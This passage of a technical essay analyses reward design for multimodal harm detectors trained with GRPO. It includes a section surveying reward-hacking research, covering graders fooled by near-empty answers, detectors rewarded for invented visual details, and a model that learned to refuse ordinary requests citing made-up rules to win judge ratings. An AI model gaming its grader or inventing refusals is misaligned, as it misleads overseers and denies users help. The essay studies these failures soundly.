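Each letter is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $V$ requires a visual word such as "image", "person" or "scene". $T$ requires a textual word such as "text", "caption" or "words". $B$ requires a linking word such as "together", "because" or "implies". $A$ adds a bonus if all three kinds of word are present, and $G$ deducts points for generic or circular phrases.

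The sentence "The image and the text together cause harm" satisfies the first four conditions. Its score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.10, which the program caps at 1. The sentence would fit any harmful item in the dataset, but even if the program classified it as generic, it would still score 0.80. A better rationale might be "A printer is turning out 100-dollar bills, and 'look like a million bucks' makes forging them sound glamorous." This contains none of the example words, so it would score 0 unless the full lists included some of its words.

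In the inference section, the consistency reward counts phrases that indicate harm ($c_h$), phrases that indicate something benign ($c_b$) and negated harm phrases ($c_n$), such as "not harmful". Its rules for these counts depend on the verdict.

| Reward | If the verdict is "harmful" | If the verdict is "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | $c_b > c_h$ and $c_n > 0$ | $c_h > c_b + c_n + 1$ |
| +1 | $c_h > c_b$ | $c_b > 0$ or $c_n > 0$ |
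| +0.35 | Otherwise | Otherwise |

The program applies the rules from top to bottom. An answer without a valid verdict gets −0.5.

These counts can catch a rationale that describes a harmless joke and then ends in "harmful", but they allow a lot of contradiction. A rationale with two harm phrases and one benign phrase still earns the full reward for a benign verdict. The empty sentence above also earns it for a "harmful" verdict if "cause harm" is on the list. The "financial empowerment" rationale discusses the image and the words, connects them and argues for its benign verdict, so it would probably score well on both rewards, and only the outcome reward would penalise it.

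### How small weights become large advantages

MuPHIRM gives the text of the rationale very little weight. The raw outcome reward is +0.2 for a right verdict and −2.0 for a wrong one, and the program multiplies it by 5. The format reward checks the section markers, the verdict and the length of the answer. The table shows how much each term can change the total for answers with a valid verdict, except that the format figure covers all answers.

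| Term | Raw range | Weight | Largest effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −2.0 to 0.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Format | −1 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Evidence | −0.3 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Consistency | −0.75 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.035 |

The lower limit of −0.5 in the evidence formula never applies, because the only deduction is 0.3. Together, the three text terms can change the total by about 0.43, while the verdict changes it by 11, so a well-worded rationale cannot make up for a wrong verdict.

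In a group with mixed verdicts, the text terms therefore barely affect the advantages. Suppose six of eight rollouts reach the right verdict, and three of those score 1.0 on evidence while the other three score 0.3. Their total rewards differ by 0.07 × 0.7 = 0.049. The two wrong verdicts raise the group's standard deviation to about 4.8, so the right answers get advantages of +0.58 and +0.57.

Now suppose all eight verdicts are right. Four rollouts score 1.0 on evidence, four score 0.3, and the other terms are equal. The total rewards are still only 0.049 apart, with each rollout 0.0245 above or below the mean. But the standard deviation is now also 0.0245, so

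$$A = \frac{\pm 0.0245}{0.0245} = \pm 1.$$

These are the same advantages as in a group with four right and four wrong verdicts, so a difference in wording now affects the update as much as a difference in verdict would. Lowering the evidence weight wouldn't help unless it became so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero mattered. The same is true of the weight of ExPO-HM's entropy term.

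If the four higher-scoring rationales use the stock sentence and the other four describe the printer in detail but lack the right linking words, training makes the stock sentence more likely and the detailed descriptions less likely, even though all eight verdicts are correct.

Such groups are common once the model has learned the task. If each rollout is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right in 43% of groups. That share rises to 66% at 95% accuracy and 92% at 99%. As the model's verdicts improve, more of its training therefore depends on the text terms. Saha and colleagues limit this effect with a KL penalty and a very low learning rate, which keep the model close to its warm start.

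The prompt may also limit the evidence term's effect, because the model is prompted to describe "the image evidence and the visible text", and many rollouts will therefore contain the visual and textual words anyway. If all eight rollouts earn the maximum for evidence, the term has no effect on the group's advantages. A difference in consistency could then determine them. Four consistency scores of 1 and four of 0.35 lead to a difference of only 0.013 in the total reward, but again produce advantages of +1 and −1.

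The same arithmetic applies to METEOR. In the FHM experiment without a warm start, METEOR rose from 0.20 to 0.47, although its weight was only 0.05. On ArMeme it more than doubled, while macro-F1 rose by only five points. The length reward may have contributed, because an explanation as long as the reference is more likely to match its words. But one would expect these results if small text terms have a large influence whenever the labels and format are the same across a group.

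Developers can avoid the magnification by not dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the unanimous group would then be +0.0245 and −0.0245, compared with about +2.75 and −8.25 in the group with six right verdicts. The weights would have their intended meaning, but the text terms would have almost no influence in any group.

### What the extra terms added

Saha and colleagues trained versions of the detector with different combinations of rewards. The table includes a GPT model's average rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the rationales identified the reason each item was harmful or benign (the paper calls this reason the "harm mechanism").

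| Rewards | Macro-F1 | Harm mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 87.4 | 2.36 |
| Outcome, format | 88.1 | 2.23 |
| Outcome, format, evidence | 88.5 | 2.26 |
| Outcome, format, consistency | 89.2 | 2.28 |
| All four | 90.2 | 2.42 |

Macro-F1 rose with each added reward, but the ratings of the rationales did not. Adding the format reward to the outcome reward lowered the ratings, and they stayed below the outcome-only result when either the evidence or the consistency reward was also added. They exceeded that result only when all four rewards were combined. Saha and colleagues conclude that the rewards complement each other.

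The test set has only 96 items, so chance could explain much of this pattern. The rise in macro-F1 from 87.4 to 90.2, averaged over three training runs, corresponds to fewer than three items. With the outcome reward alone, scores varied by about 1.9 points between runs. The harm-mechanism rating would rise from 2.36 to 2.42 if six items gained one point each, and would fall from 2.36 to 2.26 if about ten items lost one point each. The paper gives no measure of variation for these ratings.

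If the evidence reward worked as intended, it should most clearly improve how the rationales connect image and text, which the GPT model rated separately. The label-only warm start scored 2.67 out of 3 on this and the full MuPHIRM model scored 2.68, with an adequate connection in 87 of 96 items for both. The consistency reward also had little room to help, because the rationale already supported the verdict in 94 items after the warm start, compared with 95 for MuPHIRM. The harm-mechanism rating improved more, from adequate in 74 items to 78.

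One of MuPHIRM's rationales resembles the empty sentence. The item shows nuclear cooling towers with the words "unleash the energy". In the gold rationale, the problem is that the item promotes nuclear power without mentioning accidents, radioactive waste or weapons. MuPHIRM correctly labeled the item harmful, but identified the problem as "the potential for misinterpretation and misuse of the message", which could describe almost any item. It then added a more specific but less plausible danger, that people might take the words as a call to release nuclear energy without safety protocols.

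The benefit for verdicts also depends on what MuPHIRM is compared with. In the first version of the paper, label-only training scored 73.7 on FHM, 82.8 on Harm-C and 88.8 on Harm-P. MuPHIRM, which adds GRPO to that kind of training, scored 74.1, 71.1 and 70.9. It was about 12 points worse on Harm-C and 18 on Harm-P, but it usually transferred better to other datasets. The current version gives much lower label-only scores for Harm-C and Harm-P, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. It also replaces the word lists with a verifier, a second model that scores each rationale.

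## Scoring the rationale with a second model

In the current version of their paper, Saha and colleagues replace MuPHIRM's word lists with a verifier and call the new method CHIL. CHIL keeps the label-only warm start and uses an outcome reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The verifier is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a text model with four billion parameters, about half as many as the detectors it scores. It is frozen, which means that training never changes it. For each rollout, it receives the transcribed caption, the detector's description of the item, the inference the detector draws from it and the verdict. It receives neither the image nor the correct label. It gives three scores from 0 to 3:

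| Score | Does the inference join image and text? | Does each step rest on stated evidence? | Does the verdict follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It uses only one of them, or lists both without relating them | It uses evidence missing from the description, contradicts it or misquotes the caption | The verdict contradicts the inference |
| 1 | It asserts a connection without naming what connects to what | Partly, with noticeable leaps | The inference neither supports nor opposes the verdict |
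| 2 | It relates a specific visual element to a specific textual one | Yes, and it uses the caption accurately | Yes |
| 3 | It also explains why the combination means something that neither part means alone | The description is also concrete | The rationale also names who is targeted and how, or why the item is benign |

The stock sentence "The image and the text together cause harm" should now get only 1 for connecting the image and the text, because it names nothing in either. The prompt still includes the old word lists, but only as examples, and instructs the verifier to accept equivalent phrasing and give no credit for a listed word alone.

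CHIL uses the verifier's whole probability distribution over the four scores. If the verifier gives a 10% probability to a score of 1, 60% to 2 and 30% to 3, the detector gets the weighted average, 2.2. This keeps information about how sure the verifier is. Two rationales also almost never get the same score, which matters when GRPO compares them.

### Combining the scores with the verdict

The reasoning score is the sum of the three scores divided by nine, so it lies between 0 and 1. The full reward is

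$$R = R_{out} + 0.4\,c\,R_{res}, \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is right,} \\ 0.25 & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{out}$ is the outcome reward and $R_{res}$ the reasoning score. A rollout without a description, an inference or a readable verdict gets −1, so the detector gains nothing by writing only a label. The table shows four rollouts for one item, with the advantages they would get as a group of four.

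| Verdict | Reasoning score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36 | +1.11 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.12 | +0.89 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −1 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.04 |

A right verdict always gets a reward between 1 and 1.4, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.9, so no rationale can raise a wrong verdict's reward above a right one's. In a group with both right and wrong verdicts, like this one, the verdict determines most of each response's advantage.

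When all verdicts in a group are right, GRPO magnifies differences in the reasoning score, as it did with MuPHIRM's text terms. So late in training on MuPHI, most updates may depend only on the verifier's score, even though its weight is 0.4.

Groups in which every verdict is wrong are a bigger problem. Saha and colleagues use the factor of 0.25 to keep some incentive for well-formed reasoning when the detector is wrong. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this factor in these groups. If half the rollouts have a reasoning score of 0.9 and half have 0.3, their rewards are −0.91 and −0.97, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if every verdict were right.

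The verifier's three questions would probably give the "financial empowerment" rationale a high score, as would MuPHIRM's text rewards. If all eight rollouts wrongly call the printer item benign, training makes the best-argued ones more likely and so reinforces the wrong verdict. A factor of zero would prevent this, but the detector would then learn nothing from such groups.

### An invented detail can earn full marks

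The verifier checks the reasoning against the detector's own description, but nothing checks that description against the image. Suppose the image contains no man, but a rollout describes a masked man stuffing freshly printed 100-dollar bills into a bag. The rollout infers that the bag gives "look like a million bucks" a literal meaning, so that the item presents crime as a way to look rich, which neither the man nor the phrase would suggest alone, and it concludes "harmful". Because the inference joins specific elements, rests on the stated evidence and supports the verdict, the rollout can still earn three out of three on every question and the maximum total reward of 1.4.

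A plainer rationale that correctly describes the printer might get scores of 2, 3 and 2, and a total of 1.31. In a group where every verdict is right, training would favour the invented description over the accurate one. The highest evidence score requires a concrete description, which encourages the detector to add details whether or not they are true. The verifier can catch a misquoted caption because it has the transcription, but its prompt instructs it not to judge whether the description matches the image.

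Saha and colleagues were concerned that a small model might not be competent to supervise a larger one, so they withheld the image from the verifier and asked it only about the consistency of a text. They argue that a four-billion-parameter model answers such questions reliably, citing a dry run for which they give no error rate. Withholding the image also prevents the verifier from penalising a correct description because it has misread the picture. Since the verifier doesn't judge whether the item is harmful, it is also less likely to reward rationales merely for reaching the conclusion it would have reached.

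Because the verifier doesn't see the image, a high score is only partial evidence of grounding, which requires that the claims be true and that they support the interpretation. The verifier can check much of the support, but it can check the truth only of claims about the caption. It doesn't test faithfulness either, because a verdict can follow perfectly from an inference that the detector wrote to justify it.

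### What the verifier added

Saha and colleagues also trained three detectors on MuPHI with GRPO and the outcome reward alone. These detectors still had to write a description and an inference, so comparing them with CHIL isolates the effect of scoring the reasoning with the verifier. Comparing CHIL with the warm start would mix that effect with the effect of the outcome reward.

GPT-5.4-mini, a different model from the verifier, rated the rationales by comparing them with MuPHI's gold rationales. It gave up to 3 points each for the visual evidence, the textual evidence, the connection between the two, and the harm mechanism, and up to 1 point for whether the rationale supported the verdict. The highest possible average across the five criteria is therefore 2.6. Transfer is the mean macro-F1 on FHM, Harm-C and Harm-P.

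| Detector | Training | Average rating | Harm mechanism | MuPHI macro-F1 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Warm start | 2.263 | 2.167 | 77.2 | 51.2 |
| | Outcome only | 2.250 | 2.125 | 85.2 | 54.7 |
| | Outcome and verifier | 2.327 | 2.312 | 85.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Warm start | 2.233 | 2.146 | 88.4 | 59.0 |
| | Outcome only | 2.254 | 2.271 | 95.8 | 62.6 |
| | Outcome and verifier | 2.321 | 2.375 | 96.9 | 62.7 |
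| InternVL3-8B | Warm start | 2.260 | 2.354 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| | Outcome only | 2.271 | 2.271 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| | Outcome and verifier | 2.301 | 2.375 | 90.6 | 53.9 |

The verifier raised the three detectors' average ratings by 0.077, 0.067 and 0.030. The paper calls these gains of 7.7, 6.7 and 3.0 points, which makes them sound larger than they are. They are about 3%, 3% and 1% of the highest possible rating. Ratings for the harm mechanism, usually the weakest part of a rationale, improved the most on average. Qwen3-VL's gain of 0.187 on this part is equivalent to one more point on 18 of the 96 test items, and the other two detectors' gains are each equivalent to one more point on ten items.

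These gains are small, but all three detectors show them. The outcome reward alone hardly changed the rationales' average rating, even though it raised macro-F1 by seven or eight points for the two Qwen models. So rewarding the verdict can make a detector more accurate without making its explanations much better, and the verifier seems to add something that the outcome reward lacks.

The ratings also don't show the detectors inventing more evidence. The score for visual evidence rose slightly for all three detectors under the verifier. But this score measures whether a rationale contains the same key evidence as the gold text, so a rationale that correctly mentions the printer but also invents a masked man might lose few points.

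The verifier made no measurable difference to transfer. Compared with outcome-only GRPO, the scores changed by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was 2.3 points. This weakens Saha and colleagues' central hypothesis that a detector optimised to reason correctly about image and text together will do better on unfamiliar datasets. CHIL usually transfers better than label-only training in their main results. But in the ablation, the two Qwen models made nearly all their transfer gains with the outcome reward alone, and InternVL3 transferred best before any GRPO. The score for reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the cause when a detector trained on MuPHI transfers better. Sampling whole answers and rewarding the right verdicts may be enough to produce the improvement.

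The verifier had a much larger effect when Qwen2.5-VL was trained and tested on the same dataset, Harm-C. The model scored 74.2 after label-only training, 55.0 after outcome-only GRPO and 77.0 with the verifier. On Harm-P, the scores were 66.0, 61.5 and 67.7. On MuPHI and FHM, adding the verifier raised macro-F1 by only about one point. So on two of the four datasets, the outcome reward alone made a good starting model worse, and adding the verifier prevented this.

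It isn't clear why. Apart from the factor $c$, the reasoning term contains no information about the correct label, so it can't directly correct a drift toward one class. It may make training more stable by keeping the verdict tied to the inference. The results are for one detector, and the table doesn't show how much outcome-only training varied between runs, so one failed run could account for part of the drop. Outcome-only training on Harm-C might also transfer badly, in which case the verifier would help transfer from Harm-C, but the ablation on MuPHI can't show this.

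Without some reward for the text, the reasoning may also disappear. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study of moderation at Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded detectors only for the right label. The reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and sometimes to almost nothing before a bare "true" or "false". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, mainly because shorter texts make fewer claims that can be wrong. Supervised training before reinforcement learning preserved the reasoning, but it also led to more rationales that were well structured, plausible and unsupported by the policy in the prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue for scoring the reasoning against a rubric, since moderation has no equivalent of the compiler that checks a program. CHIL prevents the reasoning from disappearing completely by requiring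 a description and an inference, and it uses the verifier to discourage empty ones.

### A guide model that knows the label

*BLM-Guard*, the system for checking video advertisements, also uses a second model, but gives it the answer. Its reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{rule} + r_{format} + r_{SCA\text{-}R}.$$

The rule term gives 1 point if both the risk scenario and the type of violation match the label, and 0.5 if only the scenario does. The format term is worth another point. For the last term, a "guide model" receives the reasoning, the correct labels and the platform's guidelines. It writes its own principles for judging the answer, such as causal clarity or the attribution of risk, and assigns each a weight. It then scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle and adds up the weighted scores.

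Suppose an advertisement exaggerates how much money people can earn, and a rollout names the right scenario but the wrong violation. The guide model gives causal clarity a weight of 0.6 and risk attribution a weight of 0.4, and scores the rollout 1 and 0.5 on them. The last term is then 0.8, and the total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.3. Another rollout names both the scenario and the violation correctly but scores only 0.5 and 0 on the same principles, so it also earns 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3. The weights are invented, but the example shows that a convincing explanation can make up for a mistake in the answer, although in CHIL it can't make up for a wrong verdict.

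Because the guide model is given the label, it can detect a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion, such as the "financial empowerment" rationale, which CHIL's verifier would score highly. Writing new principles each time also lets the guide model adapt to the advertisement and to changes in policy. But it writes them separately for each answer, and GRPO compares answers to the same item. If the guide model scores one answer mainly on causal clarity and another mainly on risk attribution, part of the difference in their scores comes from the criteria. CHIL avoids this by using the same three questions for every answer.

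Adding the guide model had a large effect in the ablation. Strict accuracy counts an answer as correct only if both the scenario and the violation type are right. F1 is calculated for the risky class, and a model based on GPT-4o scored the consistency of the reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with policy rules | 78.3% | 86.7 | 0.776 |
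| + rule-based reward | 80.1% | 89.4 | 0.781 |
| + guide model | 91.4% | 96.9 | 0.845 |

The guide model added 11.3 points of strict accuracy, whereas CHIL's verifier added between 0 and 5.3 points of macro-F1 on MuPHI. The difference may arise because the guide model is given the label. Its score reflects whether the conclusion is right, so it gives the detector a second, more graded reward for the answer. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that better reasoning led to better decisions. Giving the guide model the reasoning and guidelines but not the labels would help separate the effect of better reasoning from that of the extra reward.

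The accuracy figures come from comparison with human labels. The consistency score is weaker evidence because another model judges whether the reasoning fits moderation principles, which is close to what training rewarded. The guide model's listed inputs also don't include the video, so an invented detail that fits the correct label, such as a false income claim that nobody in the advertisement makes, could pass here too.

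### Learning to please the grader

Once a model's opinion becomes part of the reward, training can exploit its errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{true} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{true}$ is the real quality of an answer, $B$ is the effect of the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of real quality. If all the rationales in a group are equally good and reach the same verdict, their scores differ only because of bias and noise, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

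Most experiments on this problem use mathematics, where researchers can check the grader's score against the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong graders accept answers that consist only of an opening such as "Solution", even when the graders are given a reference answer. The researchers discovered this after a training run collapsed.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tests graders that, like CHIL's verifier, must judge a solution without knowing the correct answer. Wang trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the grader's approval as the only reward. The table shows a half-billion-parameter model's results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

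| Size of grader | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger graders were harder to exploit, but none of the three led to a lasting gain in accuracy. A reward based on the true answers raised the accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 percentage points. Even that reward produced no detectable gain for the smaller model, so the largest grader may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat. This doesn't as easily explain why its accuracy fell under the two smaller graders.

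The accepted errors were often fluent. The seven-billion-parameter grader accepted one solution in which every step was right until the last, which gave 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. A rationale that is mostly sound but invents a masked man has the same structure. CHIL protects its verdicts better, because it checks each one against a label. The detector would more likely exploit the verifier through the rationale, where an error doesn't necessarily lower accuracy and may go unnoticed.

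Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a grader's weaknesses a model exploits first. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the starting model produces it by how often the grader wrongly accepts it and by the number of answers per training step. If a model writes a certain empty answer 2% of the time and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, a step with 256 answers produces about three undeserved rewards. Models exploited a weakness in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest product spread first. Predicting the first pattern from the grader's error rate alone was correct in only six.

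The tricks in these experiments were so rare in the original model that Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning. Without that step, no trick spread within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earn a reward, so an accepted trick gets a large advantage.

VLMs already invent visual details, and CHIL's verifier cannot reject an invented detail that fits the rest of the text. By this reasoning, invented details are a more likely problem than empty answers. However, a pattern spreads during training only if answers that contain it score better than the others in their group. If accurate rationales also get nearly full marks, the scores will neither encourage nor discourage invention. Developers could test this before training by taking several hundred accurate rationales, replacing one true detail in each with a false one,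 and comparing the verifier's scores. They could also count how often the starting model invents details.

Evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty prevents a model from exploiting its grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on GSM8K learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter grader with extra brackets and HTML tags. Both a KL penalty and the paper's own method limited this. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty did not prevent exploitation on open-ended tasks. The GSM8K grader had the true answer for comparison, which may have made exploitation easier to prevent.

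Liu, Yu and colleagues trained graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every model they trained with a grader that scored without reasoning first ended up with high scores from that grader while its ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell. Bigger graders only delayed this reward hacking. Giving a 14-billion-parameter grader a detailed rubric for each task raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but didn't prevent the hacking. CHIL's verifier is also small, uses a rubric and scores without reasoning first.

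CHIL's training on MuPHI lasted only 32 optimisation steps, eight in each of four epochs, and included a KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps. In Wang's experiments, which had no KL penalty, graders were already accepting many more wrong answers after 13 to 49 steps. The learning rates and models differ too much to compare these step counts directly. Saha and colleagues also tried repeating each MuPHI item five times. Macro-F1 on MuPHI fell from 96.9 to 94.8, while the average on Harm-C and Harm-P rose from 62.0 to 63.2. Longer training therefore didn't make the verdicts much worse, but these scores don't measure the rationales.

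Using a second model as a grader doesn't fully solve the problem. When Liu, Yu and colleagues used graders that reasoned before scoring, the trained models also got high ratings from gpt-oss-120b. One of them had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a rule it had made up and then praise its own refusal. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

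The ratings from GPT-5.4-mini are therefore better evidence for CHIL than the verifier's own scores would be, but they aren't conclusive. The gold rationales make the ratings harder to inflate, because GPT-5.4-mini compares each answer with a specific text. But its criteria overlap with the verifier's, and both favour rationales that name a mechanism and explicitly connect image and text. Part of the improvement of 0.03 to 0.08 could come from learning that style. People could find out how much of the improvement is real by comparing the rationales with the images, without knowing which training produced them.

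## Checking the rationale against the image

CHIL's verifier receives only text, so it can't tell whether a masked man mentioned in the rationale is actually in the image. Other systems check parts of the rationale against the image. Some use locations recorded in the dataset or specialised vision models, and others test whether a reader without the image can answer questions from the model's description. Researchers developed these methods for other tasks, such as finding doctored news photographs and answering questions about charts, so it isn't clear how well they would work for compositional harm.

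### Known locations in doctored news

Doctored news items are well suited to checking explanations because the dataset's creators know which faces and words they altered. In *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, Yeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called EFR on DGM4, a collection of 230,000 news photographs with captions. About two thirds of the items have a manipulated face, manipulated text or both. In one item, the manipulated parts are one of the two faces in the photograph and the word "bad" in the caption "Kelvin and Gail Morris have given the scheme a bad name".

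EFR first outputs its verdict, the type of manipulation, the coordinates of the altered face and the positions of the altered words. It then describes the photograph without mentioning the caption, analyses the caption without mentioning the photograph, and compares the two. Finally, it cites evidence at specific locations, which should match the ones it gave at the start.

The reward for a face depends on box overlap, usually called intersection over union (IoU):

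$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

In the example, the true box is 90 pixels wide and 114 high. After supervised training, the model drew a box of 93 by 117 pixels around the same face. The two boxes share 10,057 pixels and together cover 11,084, so the IoU is 0.91. A box of the right size shifted sideways by half its width would score 0.33.

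For words, the reward uses Jaccard similarity, which applies the same idea to sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If only the word "bad" is altered, the answer "bad" scores 1, "bad name" scores 1/2 and "a bad name" scores 1/3. EFR's reward converts both measures into graded scores. It also adds terms for the format, for the verdict and type of manipulation, and for whether the cited evidence is consistent with the locations given at the start.

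Unlike plain GRPO, EFR calculates a separate advantage for each task and applies it to the tokens that answer that task, so a badly placed box doesn't count against a correct label. The explanation tokens get the average of these advantages.

Yeh and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 explanations from a larger VLM that had been given the right answers. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 items. The table compares the supervised model with versions trained on different rewards. The third column gives mean average precision for the types of manipulation.

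| Training | Verdict accuracy | Type | Face IoU | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 90.65 | 81.50 | 83.22 | 75.27 |
| GRPO: format and labels | 90.84 | 77.21 | 82.13 | 75.49 |
| + faces | 90.78 | 81.35 | 83.26 | 75.80 |
| + words | 90.83 | 81.08 | 81.83 | 75.60 |
| + faces and words | 90.78 | 81.59 | 83.42 | 75.89 |
| + faces, words and consistency | 90.82 | 81.58 | 83.49 | 75.80 |

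The location rewards made little difference to the verdicts. Yeh and colleagues emphasise that these rewards raised the score for the type of manipulation by about four points. But the supervised model already scored 81.50, so the rewards mostly prevented a loss that GRPO caused when it rewarded only the format and labels.

The full system's verdicts are more accurate than IDseq's (90.8% against 88.9%), an earlier detector that doesn't give explanations. The full system locates faces about as well as IDseq on average (83.5 against 83.3). ASAP, another earlier detector, is slightly better than the full system at finding altered words (76.5 against 75.8). Without training, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B is 54.7% accurate.

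None of these rewards checks whether the sentences in the explanation are true. If EFR draws the right box and writes that the skin inside it looks unnaturally smooth, it can earn the full reward even if the skin looks normal. The paper evaluates reasoning quality with automatic measures of coherence, repetition, variety and similarity to reference texts, none of which uses the image.

### Argos and its teacher models

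Most datasets don't record where the relevant objects are. Argos, which Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, therefore uses other models, called teachers, to check locations. The model in training writes its reasoning with coordinates for the objects it mentions. For each answer, Argos then takes these steps:

1. A program extracts the coordinates, the reasoning and the final answer.
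2. A VLM chooses the scoring functions. For example, it picks an exact match for a multiple-choice answer, a 5% tolerance for a measurement or a comparison of meaning for free text. It also chooses between location checks for natural images and for charts or diagrams.
3. A detection model looks for each named object, and a segmentation model outlines it. A point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise. The location score is the average over all points.
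4. A larger VLM receives the question, image and reasoning. The probability it gives to the model's answer is the reasoning score.

If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0. If it is right, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1 + R_{location} + 0.1\,R_{reasoning}}{2.1}.$$

A right answer with three of four points inside the outlines and a reasoning score of 0.9 gets a reward of (1 + 0.75 + 0.09) / 2.1 = 0.88. If all four points miss, the reward falls to 0.52. Every wrong answer gets 0, so a group with only wrong answers has no effect on training, unlike in CHIL.

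Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 85,000 images and videos paired with grounded reasoning, then used GRPO to train it on about 4,500. Teacher models generated the reasoning, but only about 3% of their explanations were usable, and Argos filtered out the rest.

The trained model scored 49.7 on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination. The untrained model scored 45.8, and two earlier systems trained with reinforcement learning, Video-R1 and ViGoRL, scored 41.4 and 46.1. On SugarCrepe, which tests understanding of how objects and their properties combine, the trained model scored 86.4, the untrained model 85.2, Video-R1 79.9 and ViGoRL 79.1. The systems had different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

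An ablation with about 1,500 training items does isolate it, and the effect is smaller. Adding the location score to the outcome reward raised four of eight benchmark scores by 0.7 to 1.1 points, lowered three by 0.6 points and left one unchanged. Adding the reasoning score as well raised seven of the eight by 0.3 to 2.6 points. But as with ExPO-HM's entropy reward, the teacher's confidence may come from the image alone.

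In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned on grounded examples and used reinforcement learning to train one copy with Argos and another with only the outcome reward, which doesn't check grounding. On 1,500 questions from a different dataset, the outcome-only copy's points quickly became less accurate, and its answers got worse too. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on grounded examples isn't enough, because the model can go back to giving fluent but ungrounded answers. This was a small experiment on counting objects, but EFR's face IoU also fell, from 83.22 to 82.13, when GRPO rewarded only the format and labels.

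For a harm detector, this means that a warm start on accurate descriptions might not keep its descriptions accurate. Argos would help only partly, because its location score has at least three loopholes:

- The detection model searches for whatever name the trained model supplies. If a rationale mentions a "masked man" and the detection model responds by outlining a shadow, a point on the shadow counts as correct.
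- A claim without coordinates doesn't affect the score, so the model can invent a detail and leave out its location.
- The score is an average. A rationale with one true and one false point scores 0.5, but adding six easy true points raises it to 7/8 = 0.875 without removing the false claim.

### Answering questions without the image

A description can also earn a reward for being useful to a reader who can't see the image. *CapWAP* (2020) trained captioning models to supply the answers to given questions. In *Visionary-R1* (2025), a language model tries to answer the question from the caption alone, and the caption earns a reward if the answer is right.

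*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses several multiple-choice questions per image. A language model answers them from the caption, without seeing the image, and the caption's main reward is the share of questions the model answers correctly. For the printer item, a question might be "What is the money coming out of?" To stop the language model from relying on general knowledge, Yang and colleagues keep only questions that a VLM answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They also penalise captions longer than 2,048 tokens, because the captioning model could otherwise list every detail that might answer a question.

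This reward worked better than asking a VLM to rate the captions. One VLM judge gave short captions higher scores, and the model trained with it ended up writing only ":description". Another gave long captions higher scores, and the model learned to write long passages with little basis in the image. On a set of benchmarks where a language model must answer from the caption, the untrained model averaged 39.9. Training with the two judges gave 38.4 and 42.5, and CapRL++ reached 48.3. These benchmarks closely resemble the CapRL++ reward, so they favour it.

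On a separate captioning benchmark, CapRL++ raised coverage of the image from 59.3 to 73.7 but factual accuracy only from 79.3 to 80.5. The reward mainly made captions more complete. It penalizes an invented detail only if the detail leads the reader to a wrong answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the same model serve as describer and reader. It writes a description $c$ of the image and answers the question $q$. It then answers $q$ again from the description alone, and the description's reward is

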